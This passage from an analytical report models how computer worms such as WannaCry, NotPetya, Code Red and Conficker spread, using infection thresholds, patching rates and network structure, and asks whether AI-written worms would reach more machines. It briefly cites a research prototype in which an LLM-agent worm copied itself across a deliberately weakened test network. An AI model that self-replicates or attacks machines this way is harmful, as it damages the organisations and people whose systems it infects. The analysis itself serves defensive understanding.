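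Reachability explains more. Rapid7 (2017), a security company that regularly scans the internet, found just over 800,000 Windows machines offering the relevant file-sharing service directly to anyone online. That is 0.2 percent of 400 million. It quotes other researchers as confirming that up to 30 percent of the exposed machines were vulnerable, or 240,000. This matches the number of infections almost exactly, and it would be easy to conclude that WannaCry had infected every exposed machine with the flaw. It probably hadn't. The same researchers found infections on only about 2 percent of exposed machines, and many known victims were office and hospital computers behind firewalls. (Owners may have cleaned some of the exposed ones before the scan.)

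A rough split is possible if computers behind firewalls lacked the patch as often as exposed ones did, which would leave 120 million unpatched. For the number the worm could have reached, the first column below uses the midpoint of Kryptos Logic's estimate of two to three million. The second uses Kryptos Logic's testimony to Congress a month after the outbreak that the infection attempts it had blocked could have affected at least 10 to 15 million machines.

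| Reason for the gap | Reduction if 2.5 million were reachable | Reduction if 12.5 million were reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 3 times | 3 times |
| Unreachability | 48 times | 10 times |
| Interruption | 11 times | 54 times |
| All three multiplied | about 1,700 times | about 1,700 times |

On these assumptions, patching had the smallest effect. That result depends on the 30 percent figure, which comes from machines that people had carelessly left open to the internet. If 95 percent of the shielded machines had the patch, patching alone would account for a factor of 20.

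The order of the other two is also uncertain. The larger estimate rests on 60 million blocked attempts, which are a bad proxy for machines because a single hospital produced 275,000 of them in two days. After the kill switch was activated, the worm stopped running as soon as it infected a new machine and left no lasting copy, so neighbouring machines could infect that machine repeatedly. Kryptos Logic also had some interest in a high figure, since its own researcher had stopped the worm. But the smaller estimate probably understates how many machines WannaCry could have reached, because machines infected after the kill switch did not pass it on.

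Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry could have infected tens of millions of machines if it had not been interrupted. Halstead and Righetti calculate that a version using an unpatched flaw would infect all 400 million machines with the software after 13 more hours of steady doubling. They assume that every one of these machines is reachable, and they consider the upper end of their calculation too high.

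### NotPetya

NotPetya had a much narrower way in, arriving on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. The maker said the program was on a million machines, according to iNFOnews. From there the worm spread inside each organisation's network but did not search the internet for other networks. It crossed borders because companies such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk had linked their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. It could also use passwords it found on infected computers, so it reached machines that had the patch.

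Estimates of how many machines NotPetya infected differ by a factor of more than 30. On the day of the outbreak, Microsoft (2017) counted over 12,500 machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. Its later figure was fewer than 20,000 machines worldwide, more than 70 percent of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Halstead and Righetti use 664,000 worldwide, including about 500,000 in Ukraine. They trace the Ukrainian figure to one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security firm, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped.

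Microsoft's figure is almost certainly too low. It implies fewer than 6,000 infected machines outside Ukraine, but Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Some of those may not have been infected, since a company that has shut everything down in a hurry may find it easier to rebuild every machine, but the gap is still very wide. A likely cause is that Microsoft relied on reports sent by the infected computers, which couldn't send them once their disks were wiped.

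The only support for the high figure is another guess. Dmytro Shymkiv, a Ukrainian official who had once run Microsoft's business in the country, told the Associated Press that the worm had compromised about 10 percent of PCs. Fox Business' *Ukraine official* quotes him calling this a "guesstimate" and limiting it to government offices and companies. Halstead and Righetti apply the 10 percent to all computers in Ukraine, which would make the outbreak larger than he claimed. If 500,000 was a tenth of office PCs, Ukraine had five million of them, which is plausible for a country of over 40 million people.

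Sources agree much more closely on where the infections were. Over 70 percent were in Ukraine according to Microsoft's data, and CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal database, gives a figure of 80 percent. The entry also records that Ukraine, the United States and Britain officially attributed the attack to Russia. Security MEA reported that Microsoft had concluded the worm's limited reach was deliberate.

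### How much of an organisation a worm takes

The reach of a worm that attacks organisations depends on the share of networks it enters and the share of machines it infects in each. If the networks are of similar size, a worm that enters 5 percent of them and infects 80 percent of the machines in each reaches 4 percent of all machines, and so does one that enters 20 percent and infects 20 percent of the machines in each. In the second case, most of the affected organisations could probably keep working.

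NotPetya disabled large parts of the networks it entered. Halstead and Righetti, drawing mostly on the journalist Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, list a Ukrainian bank that lost 90 percent of its computers, the Ukrainian post office, which lost 70 percent of its computers while staff tried to shut them down, and an American hospital network that lost every Windows machine. Maersk nearly lost all its data. One server in Ghana, which held a copy of the records that control access to the company's network, survived because a power cut had switched it off before the worm arrived.

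The insurance industry has used much lower figures. Halstead and Righetti cite a scenario by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which a worm infects 10 to 20 percent of the computers in most sectors. Cambridge researchers did the work, and their table differs slightly from that summary. It groups infected companies by the share of their machines they lose. The 10 to 20 percent group is the largest in every kind of sector, but it never includes more than 45 percent of infected companies. Between 3 and 15 percent lose over 40 percent of their machines, depending on how vulnerable their sector is.

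The NotPetya cases therefore do not contradict the table. If the worm entered 1,000 organisations, the table implies that between 30 and 150 of them would fall in the top band, and journalists write about those rather than firms that lost 3 percent of their laptops. Finding the typical loss would require a list of all the organisations that NotPetya entered, and no such list seems to exist.

The Cambridge figures come from an internal dataset of past malware, adjusted after interviews with experts, so outsiders can't check them. The upper limit for worms inside a network is given as "40%+", which is not a limit. The worm in the Cambridge scenario also enters each company by email. Halstead and Righetti treat the scenario as some evidence that even a very bad outbreak would infect tens of millions of machines rather than hundreds of millions. That gives it too much weight, because the total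 of 30 million in the basic scenario follows from assumed shares. The table is a reasonable guess at an average for ransomware. For a worm that can reuse passwords across a network with few internal barriers, 70 to 90 percent is a better planning figure.

### Would an AI-written worm reach more?

The two worms of 2017 reached a small share of all machines. WannaCry infected 230,000 computers, or 0.01 percent of two billion, and the high estimate for NotPetya is 0.03 percent. The email worms may have reached a far larger share.

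A fixed-code worm written with AI would face the same limits. AI could help by finding a flaw before a patch exists. On the rough split above, that would have tripled WannaCry's potential victims, or multiplied them by 20 if more machines were patched than it appeared, but it would not have made any more machines reachable. The number of exposed machines has also fallen. *National Exposure Index* (Rudis, Beardsley and colleagues, 2017) confirmed over a million machines of all kinds offering the file-sharing service that WannaCry attacked, and Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) found 593,749.

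Far more of the machines within reach would be vulnerable to an adaptive worm, but it still could not connect to a computer that is off or behind a firewall with no gaps. It would get into more networks, though. If a company has three machines exposed to the internet, and each has a 5 percent chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others, the worm has a 14 percent chance of getting in. With the same three machines exposed but a 40 percent chance for each, the worm has a 78 percent chance of getting in. Once it is in, everything connected to those three machines is within reach too.

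N is unknown for such a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the University of Toronto prototype copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines, but the researchers had deliberately made their test network vulnerable. The result shows what the worm could do with weak machines, but not how common such machines are in a real company.

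### Does a mix of software protect anyone?

If a country's computers ran ten different operating systems in equal numbers, a worm built for one of them could infect at most a tenth of the computers. If it searched for targets at random, it would also spread a tenth as fast as it would if they all ran that system. WannaCry, for example, did not infect computers running Windows 10. In the Cambridge scenario, enabling the worm to attack a second operating system raises the share of devices at risk from 43 to 97 percent and roughly doubles the number of infected companies.

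Witty is the best counterexample. It attacked a product running at perhaps one in 360,000 internet addresses, and it reached nearly all of those machines before anyone could react. Software variety didn't protect these victims, although it protected everyone else. Shannon and Moore concluded that any program with even a small user base could be a target if it had a suitable flaw.

Variety also protects networks by making attackers write more exploits, but AI could make exploits easier to write. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the Toronto team's paper, reports that the prototype could spread without help across a network of different kinds of machines. Shared passwords further weaken this protection, because an administrator's password may let a worm into machines regardless of which system they run.

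An organisation's choice between running one system and several depends partly on what kind of loss it can bear. Suppose a worm has a 10 percent chance of being able to infect any given system. A company that runs one system has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If the chances are independent, a company that divides its machines equally among five systems has a 41 percent chance of losing something, but only one chance in 100,000 of losing everything. The average loss is 10 percent of machines in both cases. The second company will have more incidents and more software to patch, but it will nearly always have working computers left to rebuild from, whereas Maersk had only one, in Ghana, which survived by luck.

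## When an outbreak takes off, dies out or lingers

In the growth equation, an outbreak ends only when the worm runs out of machines to infect. In practice, people also clean infected machines, switch them off or disconnect them. If they do this faster than the worm spreads, the outbreak shrinks no matter how many vulnerable machines are left. If they are slower, the worm can last for years.

### The take-off threshold

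Let γ, the removal rate, be the share of infected machines that people clean or cut off per hour. An infection then lasts 1/γ hours on average. Removal subtracts γi from the growth of the infected share:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

Near the start, 1 − i is almost 1, so the infected share grows at a rate of β − γ. It rises if β is larger than γ and falls if β is smaller. The ratio of the two is the reproduction number, R0 = β/γ. While nearly all other machines are still vulnerable, an infected machine causes β new infections an hour for an average of 1/γ hours, so R0 is the average number of machines it infects before someone removes it.

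With an R0 of 0.5, 100 infected machines infect 50 others, which infect 25 more, and so on until the outbreak totals 200 machines. When R0 is below 1, each starting machine leads on average to 1/(1 − R0) infections, counting itself. At an R0 of 0.9 that is ten, so an attacker who began with 10,000 hijacked machines could reach 100,000, even though each round of infections would be smaller than the last.

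If owners protect a share p of the vulnerable machines before an outbreak, the worm fails to infect that share of those it finds, and each infected machine infects only R0(1 − p) others. That number is below 1 when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0.

Code Red's β was 1.8 per hour in July 2001. If owners had cleaned machines after a day on average, R0 would have been 1.8 × 24, or about 43. To prevent take-off, they would have had to protect about 98 percent of the vulnerable machines in advance. With no protection, they would have had to clean machines within 1/1.8 hours, or 33 minutes, on average. Combining faster cleaning with advance protection would have been easier. Cleaning machines after four hours on average would have cut R0 to 7.2 and the share that needed protection to 86 percent.

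Faster worms leave much less room.

| Outbreak | β | R0 if infections last a day | Share to protect in advance | Average cleaning time that would stop it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, August 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 17 | 94% | 86 minutes |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.8 per hour | 43 | 98% | 33 minutes |
| Witty, March 2004 | 0.16 per minute | 230 | 99.6% | 6 minutes |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 4.2 to 7 per minute | 6,000 to 10,000 | Over 99.98% | 9 to 14 seconds |

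Witty damaged the computers it infected, but this barely slowed its spread. Even with half of them lost in twelve hours, its R0 was still roughly 170.

Assuming a constant γ overstates how fast defenders clean up early in an outbreak. They can't start until they notice the worm, so the real γ starts near zero and rises later, as it did with Code Red.

The threshold is the same whether or not owners patch the machines they clean, but the outcome is very different. If cleaned machines become immune, a worm with an R0 of 2 infects about 80 percent of the vulnerable population and then disappears. If they can be reinfected, the worm persists indefinitely at the level where new infections balance removals. The share of the vulnerable population infected at any given time is then 1 − 1/R0, or half for an R0 of 2.

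### Early failure

A worm with an R0 above 1 can still die out if somebody happens to clean the first few machines quickly. Let q be the chance that an outbreak from one machine dies out. The next event is a removal with probability γ/(β + γ), which ends the outbreak. Otherwise it is a new infection, and then both machines' lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = γ/(β + γ) + q² × β/(β + γ)

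and for an R0 above 1 the solution is q = 1/R0. A worm with an R0 of 2 fails half the time from a single machine, but only once in 1,024 outbreaks from ten. Code Red, with an R0 of 43, would have failed about 2 percent of the time.

In theory, chance also ends outbreaks that have taken off. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) points out that in any finite network where cleaned machines can be reinfected, all of them will eventually be clean at once by chance. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008) note in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* that this could take a very long time, possibly the age of the universe.

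The best evidence on how often malware fails comes from the viruses of the 1990s, which mostly travelled on floppy disks. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) drew on six years of incident records from several hundred thousand office PCs. Of the thousands of viruses that existed for those machines, fewer than 10 percent had appeared in a real incident. Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the past year's incidents, and most of the other hundred or so turned up just once. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to their being below the threshold. Some probably never had much chance to spread because they existed mainly in researchers' collections.

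Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, tracked 814 viruses using reports that Virus Bulletin collected between 1996 and 2000. Many vanished within two months. The rest disappeared gradually, with a typical lifetime of 6 to 14 months depending on the type, although anti-virus software could usually detect a new virus within days or weeks. The data omit viruses that died out before anyone reported them. They also omit viruses that outlasted the study, because the researchers counted only those that appeared and died out within the four years.

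R0 can also fall because computers change. The Brain virus of 1987 spread when people started their PCs from floppy disks, and it became rare once most PCs started from hard disks. A brief clean-up has a less lasting effect. In March 1992, a media scare about the Michelangelo virus led people around the world to check their PCs, and they found the more common Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and colleagues recorded fewer incidents for a few months before the numbers rose again.

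### How the network moves the threshold

So far, this section has assumed that any infected machine can reach any vulnerable one. In 1991, Kephart and White modelled a network in which a machine can infect only those it has links to, such as PCs whose owners swap disks. If an infection crosses each link at a rate b, and machines have k links on average, it dies out when b/γ is below 1/k. This is the R0 rule with b × k in place of β. However, the infection spreads more slowly, because most of a machine's few contacts are soon infected. White and colleagues found that growth in such a network could be roughly linear.

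The average number of links is misleading when a few machines have far more than the rest. These hubs are both easier to infect and able to infect more machines. For networks of this kind, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani replaced 1/k with the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. Suppose 99 percent of machines have 4 links and 1 percent have 400. The average is about 8, which would put the threshold for b/γ at 1/8. The average square is about 1,616, so the corrected threshold is 8/1,616, or about 1/200. An infection with b/γ 25 times below the first threshold could therefore still be close to taking off.

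Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied "scale-free" networks, where the number of machines with k links falls as a power of k and the largest hubs have very many links. As such a network grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, so even a very weak infection can persist, though at a very low level. In their main example, machines have six links on average, and the infected share is approximately 2e^(−γ/3b). At a b/γ of 0.05, less than a third of the ordinary threshold, the infection would remain on about 0.25 percent of machines. They thought this explained why so many viruses survived for months without becoming common.

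Real networks are finite, so they do have a threshold, but it is low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002) that the threshold in one type of network with 10,000 machines would be close to a tenth of that in a network with evenly spread links. According to a later review, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), ignoring hubs can make the estimated threshold too high by a factor of ten or more.

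Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a threshold for any network, 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are linked. If every machine has exactly k links, λ equals k. Hubs and dense clusters raise λ, which lowers the threshold. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief and colleagues obtained the same threshold for outbreaks in which cleaned machines become immune.

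If 200 computers in a company's office can all reach one another, λ is at least 199 for the whole network, however sparse the rest of it is. A worm could therefore persist in that office while dying out everywhere else. Even if 98 percent of a country's machines are protected, an office that has protected none of its own can still have an outbreak.

The scale-free model depends on an assumption about how people and computers connect, and measurements have not supported it well. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues (2004), in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, examined four networks that malware had used:

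- Within a company, nearly every machine can contact every other over the internet protocol, so there are no special hubs.
- In a corporate network of 382 machines linked by shared administrator accounts, the machines fell into four groups by number of links.
- The address books at a large university had some well-connected users, but their links did not follow a power law.
- Neither did the links between people who had exchanged email in a large corporate department over four months.

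These differences affect which defences are worth trying. In a scale-free network, immunising a few hubs can stop an infection. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that this would require immunising the best-connected 10 percent of users in the address-book network and 87 percent in the email-traffic network. They also noted that the relevant network depends on how a worm finds targets, so the same computers can have several thresholds.

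The simple threshold fits Code Red and Slammer fairly well because they tried addresses at random, though machines behind firewalls were the main exception. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wrote that nobody had ever found a virus growing exponentially in the wild. Later the same year, Code Red grew exponentially on a network where every exposed machine could reach every other.

### The WannaCry model with a dormant state

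Chernikova and colleagues added a dormant state to their model to account for the pauses in WannaCry's traffic. A clean machine can become infected, and an infected one can either recover for good or go dormant. A dormant machine eventually becomes active again.

R0 is still the infection rate β divided by the recovery rate. Dormancy interrupts a machine's infectious time without shortening it, so the machine infects just as many others but takes longer to do so. For one of the recordings, the average estimated rates are 0.16 for infection, 0.11 for recovery, 0.79 for going dormant and 0.06 for waking up. At these rates, a machine spends over 90 percent of its infected time dormant, and early growth is about 13 times slower than without dormancy. An outbreak can therefore look weak for a while even though it is above the threshold.

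The researchers made their recordings by running WannaCry on 51 isolated virtual machines, with three settings for the number of parallel searches and five for the pause between them. They compared their model with three simpler ones, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Their model scored best in 14 of the 15 runs. In the remaining run, hardly any machines were infected until a sudden jump at the end, and a model with a delay before machines become infectious did much better.

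This is good evidence for pauses but weak evidence about the 2017 outbreak. Each run infected only five to ten machines, and the model has four rates to estimate. In some runs, the estimated infection and recovery rates moved together, so quite different pairs of values fitted the data about equally well. The model also counts machines as recovered if they stopped attacking before the recording ended, even if nobody had cleaned them.

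Excluding the odd run, the average estimates imply R0 values of about 0.7 to 1.6. These aren't comparable with Code Red's 43, which assumes that people take a day to clean a machine. The laboratory values describe how the spread slowed in a small test, and they don't show how much patching or cleaning would have stopped WannaCry.

### Code Red's returns

When Code Red started spreading again on 1 August 2001, many machines were still vulnerable. Restarting an infected machine removed the worm, but Moore and colleagues note that the machine could be reinfected as soon as it was back online. During the July outbreak, infection attempts were so frequent that many machines became infected while their owners were installing the patch. On 4 August a different worm, Code Red II, began exploiting the same flaw.

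Cleaning machines without patching them delays a worm only briefly. Suppose owners had cleaned all but ten of the roughly 275,000 machines infected in August and patched none of them. At a β of 0.7 per hour, the worm would have recovered in about ln(27,500)/0.7 hours, or less than 15 hours, if nobody intervened.

### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread among Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch, and a new version of the worm had more ways to spread. Estimates of the number of infected machines that month ranged from about 9 million to 15 million.

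Each day, machines infected with Conficker looked for instructions at a new list of 250 web domains. Defenders had to block every domain, because the attackers could take control by registering just one. In early 2009 Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a report for ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, describes a containment effort of nearly a year.

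The group kept the attackers away from most of the infected machines, but small mistakes on two occasions in March let the attackers update some of them. The new version used 50,000 domains a day and could also receive updates from other infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that in April the attackers used it to sell fake anti-virus software at $50 to $100 a copy, and that close to a million people bought it.

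Blocking the domains stopped the attackers from using most of the machines, but the worm kept spreading. In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the group began its work. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. No new patch explains the timing. Police arrested several people connected with the fake software in 2011, but the decline had already started.

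Their study used logs of infected machines in 62 countries, collected from February 2009 to September 2014 through domains that defenders had taken over. They used average hourly counts of addresses to limit overcounting. They tried standard epidemic models but found the estimates hard to interpret, partly because the basic model with immunity assumes no reinfection, and some companies kept getting reinfected with Conficker. They instead fitted a curve that rises in an S shape and then declines by a steady percentage.

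The number of infected machines fell by a median of 37 percent a year. At that rate, the number halves in about a year and a half and falls by 90 percent in five years. It fell by 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the worm and the patch had come out before it.

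Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres to help internet providers tell customers about infections and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries. The comparison included only a handful of them, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have reasonably given Conficker low priority because its creators no longer controlled it, leaving the centres little chance to make a difference. Staff in Germany said much of the country's response had come before its centre opened.

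Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleanup. Even so, infections at both providers peaked at relatively low levels. Finland, which had run a notification system since 2005, also had consistently low infection rates. Persistent work by providers may therefore help, even if the national centres made no measurable difference.

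Software piracy and technological development explained most of the variation between countries in peak Conficker infection. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. A likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so throwing out old computers may have removed it faster than clean-up campaigns did.

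Asghari and colleagues also compared the Conficker log with one for GameOver Zeus, a more recent threat. Over six weeks in 2014, about 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker log. The overlap was 6 percent when the researchers matched addresses day by day. Shared and changing addresses make these figures uncertain, but a machine that nobody has cleaned for years is probably open to other malware too.

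### What AI could change

Most new worms, including those written with AI's help, would probably still fail early. But an outbreak would become more likely if many more people released worms. If each worm had a 2 percent chance of taking off, independently of the others, 100 releases would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one outbreak. AI could also help authors find the mistakes that keep a worm below the threshold.

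If each machine infected by a slow adaptive worm infects one other a day, defenders can shrink the outbreak by cleaning infected machines in less than a day on average. They have to find those machines first, and a worm that is dormant or analysing its next target may produce little traffic to notice.

Patching would do less to keep such a worm out, since it might get back in through another weakness. The outbreak would then behave more like the version of the model in which cleaned machines can be reinfected, and it could settle at a steady level instead of dying out.

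Conficker's leftover infections did little harm because defenders had blocked the instructions that the infected machines relied on. A worm that runs its own AI model might not need instructions, so each leftover copy could go on attacking other machines. If such a worm peaked at a million infected machines and then declined at Conficker's median rate, about 100,000 would still be infected five years later.

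## Protection in place before a worm is released

Slammer infected most of its victims within ten minutes, so only defences already in place could have protected them. One such defence was a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier. Most of the large worms used flaws that already had patches, and they spread because many owners had not installed those patches.

### The gap between patch and worm

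The patch window is the time between a flaw becoming known and most affected machines having the patch. Vendors usually account for little of it. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs. For 77 percent of them, patching started within a week before or after disclosure. Owners take much longer to install a patch, so a worm's reach depends heavily on how soon it arrives after the patch is released.

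| Worm | Patch available | Worm released | Gap | Share still unpatched if it halves every 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days | 0.6% |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days | 19% |
| Code Red (widespread version) | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days | 42% |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | 49% |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 day | 97% |

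The last column is only an estimate, based on a study of 30 million internet scans, cited by Nappa and colleagues, in which the number of machines with a given flaw typically halved every 20 to 30 days. With a half-life of 25 days, the unpatched share after t days is 2^(−t/25).

The real shares of machines still vulnerable were probably higher than the formula gives. Researchers found that up to 30 percent of the machines exposed to WannaCry were vulnerable. For Conficker, the formula gives about a tenth in mid-January 2009, when a third of machines still lacked the patch. If Slammer's 75,000 victims were the 0.6 percent of flawed machines still unpatched, almost 13 million exposed machines must have had the flaw the previous summer, which seems too many for database software.

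The formula fails because people patch in bursts and then stop. After a 2002 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL was disclosed, most of the patching happened within two weeks and almost none after a month, until the Slapper worm began using the flaw and prompted a second burst. Owners of machines infected by Code Red also patched slowly until the worm started spreading again. People who ignored the original announcement patch once there is an outbreak, but by then a fast worm has already reached them.

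Some owners don't know they have the flawed software. Slammer infected machines where another product had installed Microsoft's database engine. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared, and the patches for the two programs typically came 11 days apart. Someone who had updated one program could still have the same flaw in the other.

### How quickly owners install patches

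Nappa and colleagues studied records from 2008 to 2012 covering 8.4 million Windows machines with Symantec's security software. Half of the vulnerable machines typically had the patch after 15 days for the Chrome browser and 268 days for the QuickTime media player. Seven other programs fell in between, and the tenth, a network analysis tool called Wireshark, never reached half. Chrome took 246 days to reach 90 percent, and it was the only program to reach that level for more than half of its flaws.

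These times are probably longer than those for the software that worms attack. The ten programs were mostly browsers, media players and document readers, which don't wait for connections from other machines as a server does. The count also included copies that nobody had opened for months. An earlier study that counted only browsers in use found that 97 percent of Chrome copies had a new version within 21 days.

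Automatic updates shortened the time to patch half of the machines from 41 days to 27, averaged over the programs. The comparison is rough because the figure for all users was 45 days, longer than either, so the three numbers can't describe the same set of cases. For 54 flaws with known exploits, Nappa and colleagues also found that the median share of machines already patched when the exploit appeared was at most 14 percent.

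Companies can patch much faster in an emergency. In early March 2021, attackers were breaking into Exchange servers, which many companies use to run their own email. Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) reports a total of nearly 400,000 servers on 1 March, the day before the patch came out. Just over 100,000 were still vulnerable on 9 March and about 82,000 on 12 March. Owners had therefore updated about 80 percent within ten days of the patch's release, so the number of unpatched servers halved every 4.4 days on average.

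Halstead and Righetti say that more than 92 percent of Exchange servers had the patch after 23 days. This slightly overstates patching, because the 92 percent in The Record's *Microsoft*, a news story from that month, includes servers with only a temporary mitigation. The starting figure also covers all Exchange servers, so if some never had the flaw, the real rate of patching was slower. Installing the patch did not remove attackers who were already inside, so Microsoft told owners to check for them separately.

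Recent figures for companies are less encouraging. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarises the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

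*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for the Verizon report. It counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. Also in 2025, 9 percent of cases had no near-term prospect of a fix. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, so companies weren't working more slowly, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

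Some of that growth may come from a longer CISA list or from Qualys gaining customers. Qualys also sells software for fixing flaws faster, so it has an interest in the conclusion that current methods can't keep up. Its own data suggest a setback after years of progress, since the 28-day backlog was 31 million cases, or about 45 percent of the total, at the start of the period.

Windows itself is patched faster. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft publications with two estimates: 90 percent of Windows 10 machines had a patch after a week, and 80 to 90 percent of Windows machines had one after a month. ChannelLife reports data from the security company Acronis showing that the median time to install Microsoft updates ranged from about four days to nearly 15, depending on the country. In some countries the slowest tenth of machines took months.

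None of these patching rates would have protected enough machines within a month to prevent an outbreak like Code Red, which would have required protecting about 98 percent of them. Patching still slows a worm that tries addresses at random, because it finds victims less often when fewer machines have the flaw. If owners had patched four in five of the machines that Code Red infected, its infection rate would have fallen from 1.8 per hour to 0.36. The worm would then have taken 31 hours to reach half of the remaining 72,000 machines, compared with the seven hours it needed to reach half of the full number.

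### Blaster and the changes to Windows

The Blaster worm attacked Windows 2000 and Windows XP in August 2003 through a flaw that a Polish research group had found. Microsoft released a patch on 16 July. Nine days later a Chinese group, Xfocus, published information on exploiting the flaw, which it had worked out from the patch, according to court papers. The worm appeared 17 days after that, when the patch had been available for 26 days. Reported infections rose from 30,000 machines on 12 August to 423,000 on 15 August.

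Many companies had firewalls between their networks and the internet, but few restricted traffic between their own computers, so the worm spread quickly once it was inside. Its author also programmed it to flood Microsoft's update site, which could have kept people from getting the patch. The attack failed because the worm targeted an address that only redirected visitors to the real site, and Microsoft shut that address down.

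Blaster did not spread on Windows Server 2003, although that system had the flaw the worm exploited. Microsoft had built in a check that detected the attack and shut down the affected service, so the machine lost the service but did not infect others. This is unusually direct evidence that protection inside an operating system can stop a worm even on an unpatched machine.

A year after Blaster, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall and automatic updates by default. A firewall that rejects unrequested connections protects a machine from worms that need such a connection, whichever flaw they use, including a zero-day. It doesn't help if the owner has allowed connections for file sharing, or if the worm arrives in an email that somebody opens.

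Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues (2006), in *Planet Scale Software Updates*, used Microsoft's server records to measure the effect of automatic updates. Fewer than 5 percent of the computers downloading a service pack in 2004 already had the latest patches. In January 2006, more than 90 percent of the computers contacting the update service had all previous patches. After a new security patch came out, fewer than 20 percent still needed it by the end of the following day.

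The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the two groups differ. The first consisted mostly of people who had gone looking for the service pack, and the second left out anyone who had turned updates off. Conficker later spread most in countries with high software piracy, where many people had probably turned updates off.

Automatic updates also have a built-in delay. Each computer checked for patches every 18 to 22 hours, so a machine that was always on would wait about ten hours on average after a release. Only about a fifth of machines were always on, and the rest had to wait until somebody started them.

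To stop email worms, email providers and companies began scanning messages centrally and refusing attachments that could run as programs, which can block a new worm before anyone has analysed it. If each infected computer would normally infect ten others, a filter that stops 95 percent of the worm's messages cuts that to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. One large provider can protect millions of people this way without any of them installing anything. There seem to be no before-and-after measurements of mail filters as good as those for Windows updates.

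### Why large worms became rarer

According to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Large worms then became rarer, and states were behind the recent major ones. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better security, which the earlier worms encouraged.

The timing fits, but other things changed in the same years. More households bought routers that let several computers share an address and, as a side effect, block unrequested connections. Internet providers filtered some of the traffic that worms relied on. Prosecutors also got involved, and an 18-year-old American who had released a variant of Blaster was sentenced to 18 months in prison in January 2005.

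Criminals also had reasons to prefer quieter attacks. A worm that infects a million machines attracts security companies' attention and prompts owners to install the patch, which makes the exploit useless. Someone who wants to steal data or send spam can make more money from fewer machines whose owners suspect nothing. On this view, defences may not have improved much, and people capable of writing large worms had more profitable uses for their skills.

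The later outbreaks suggest that attackers' loss of interest in noisy worms is only part of the explanation. Mirai was conspicuous, yet in 2016 it spread to hundreds of thousands of devices, many of which had weak passwords and no automatic updates. If loss of interest were the whole explanation, we would expect attackers to have left those devices alone too. Conficker also spread most where people neglected updates.

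The two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, provide better evidence. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. WannaCry appeared in May and NotPetya in June. So some attackers were willing to release a large worm soon after they got good enough exploits, which suggests that the difficulty of getting those exploits had been holding them back. Two cases can't show how many other attackers were waiting.

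The fall may also look steeper than it was. Researchers were best equipped to detect worms that tried random internet addresses, and would have missed many that stayed inside company networks. Better defences are probably the main reason amateurs stopped causing large outbreaks on PCs, while a preference for quiet attacks may explain why professionals seldom tried. Nobody has good enough data to measure how much each contributed to the fall.

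### What Windows 10 proves

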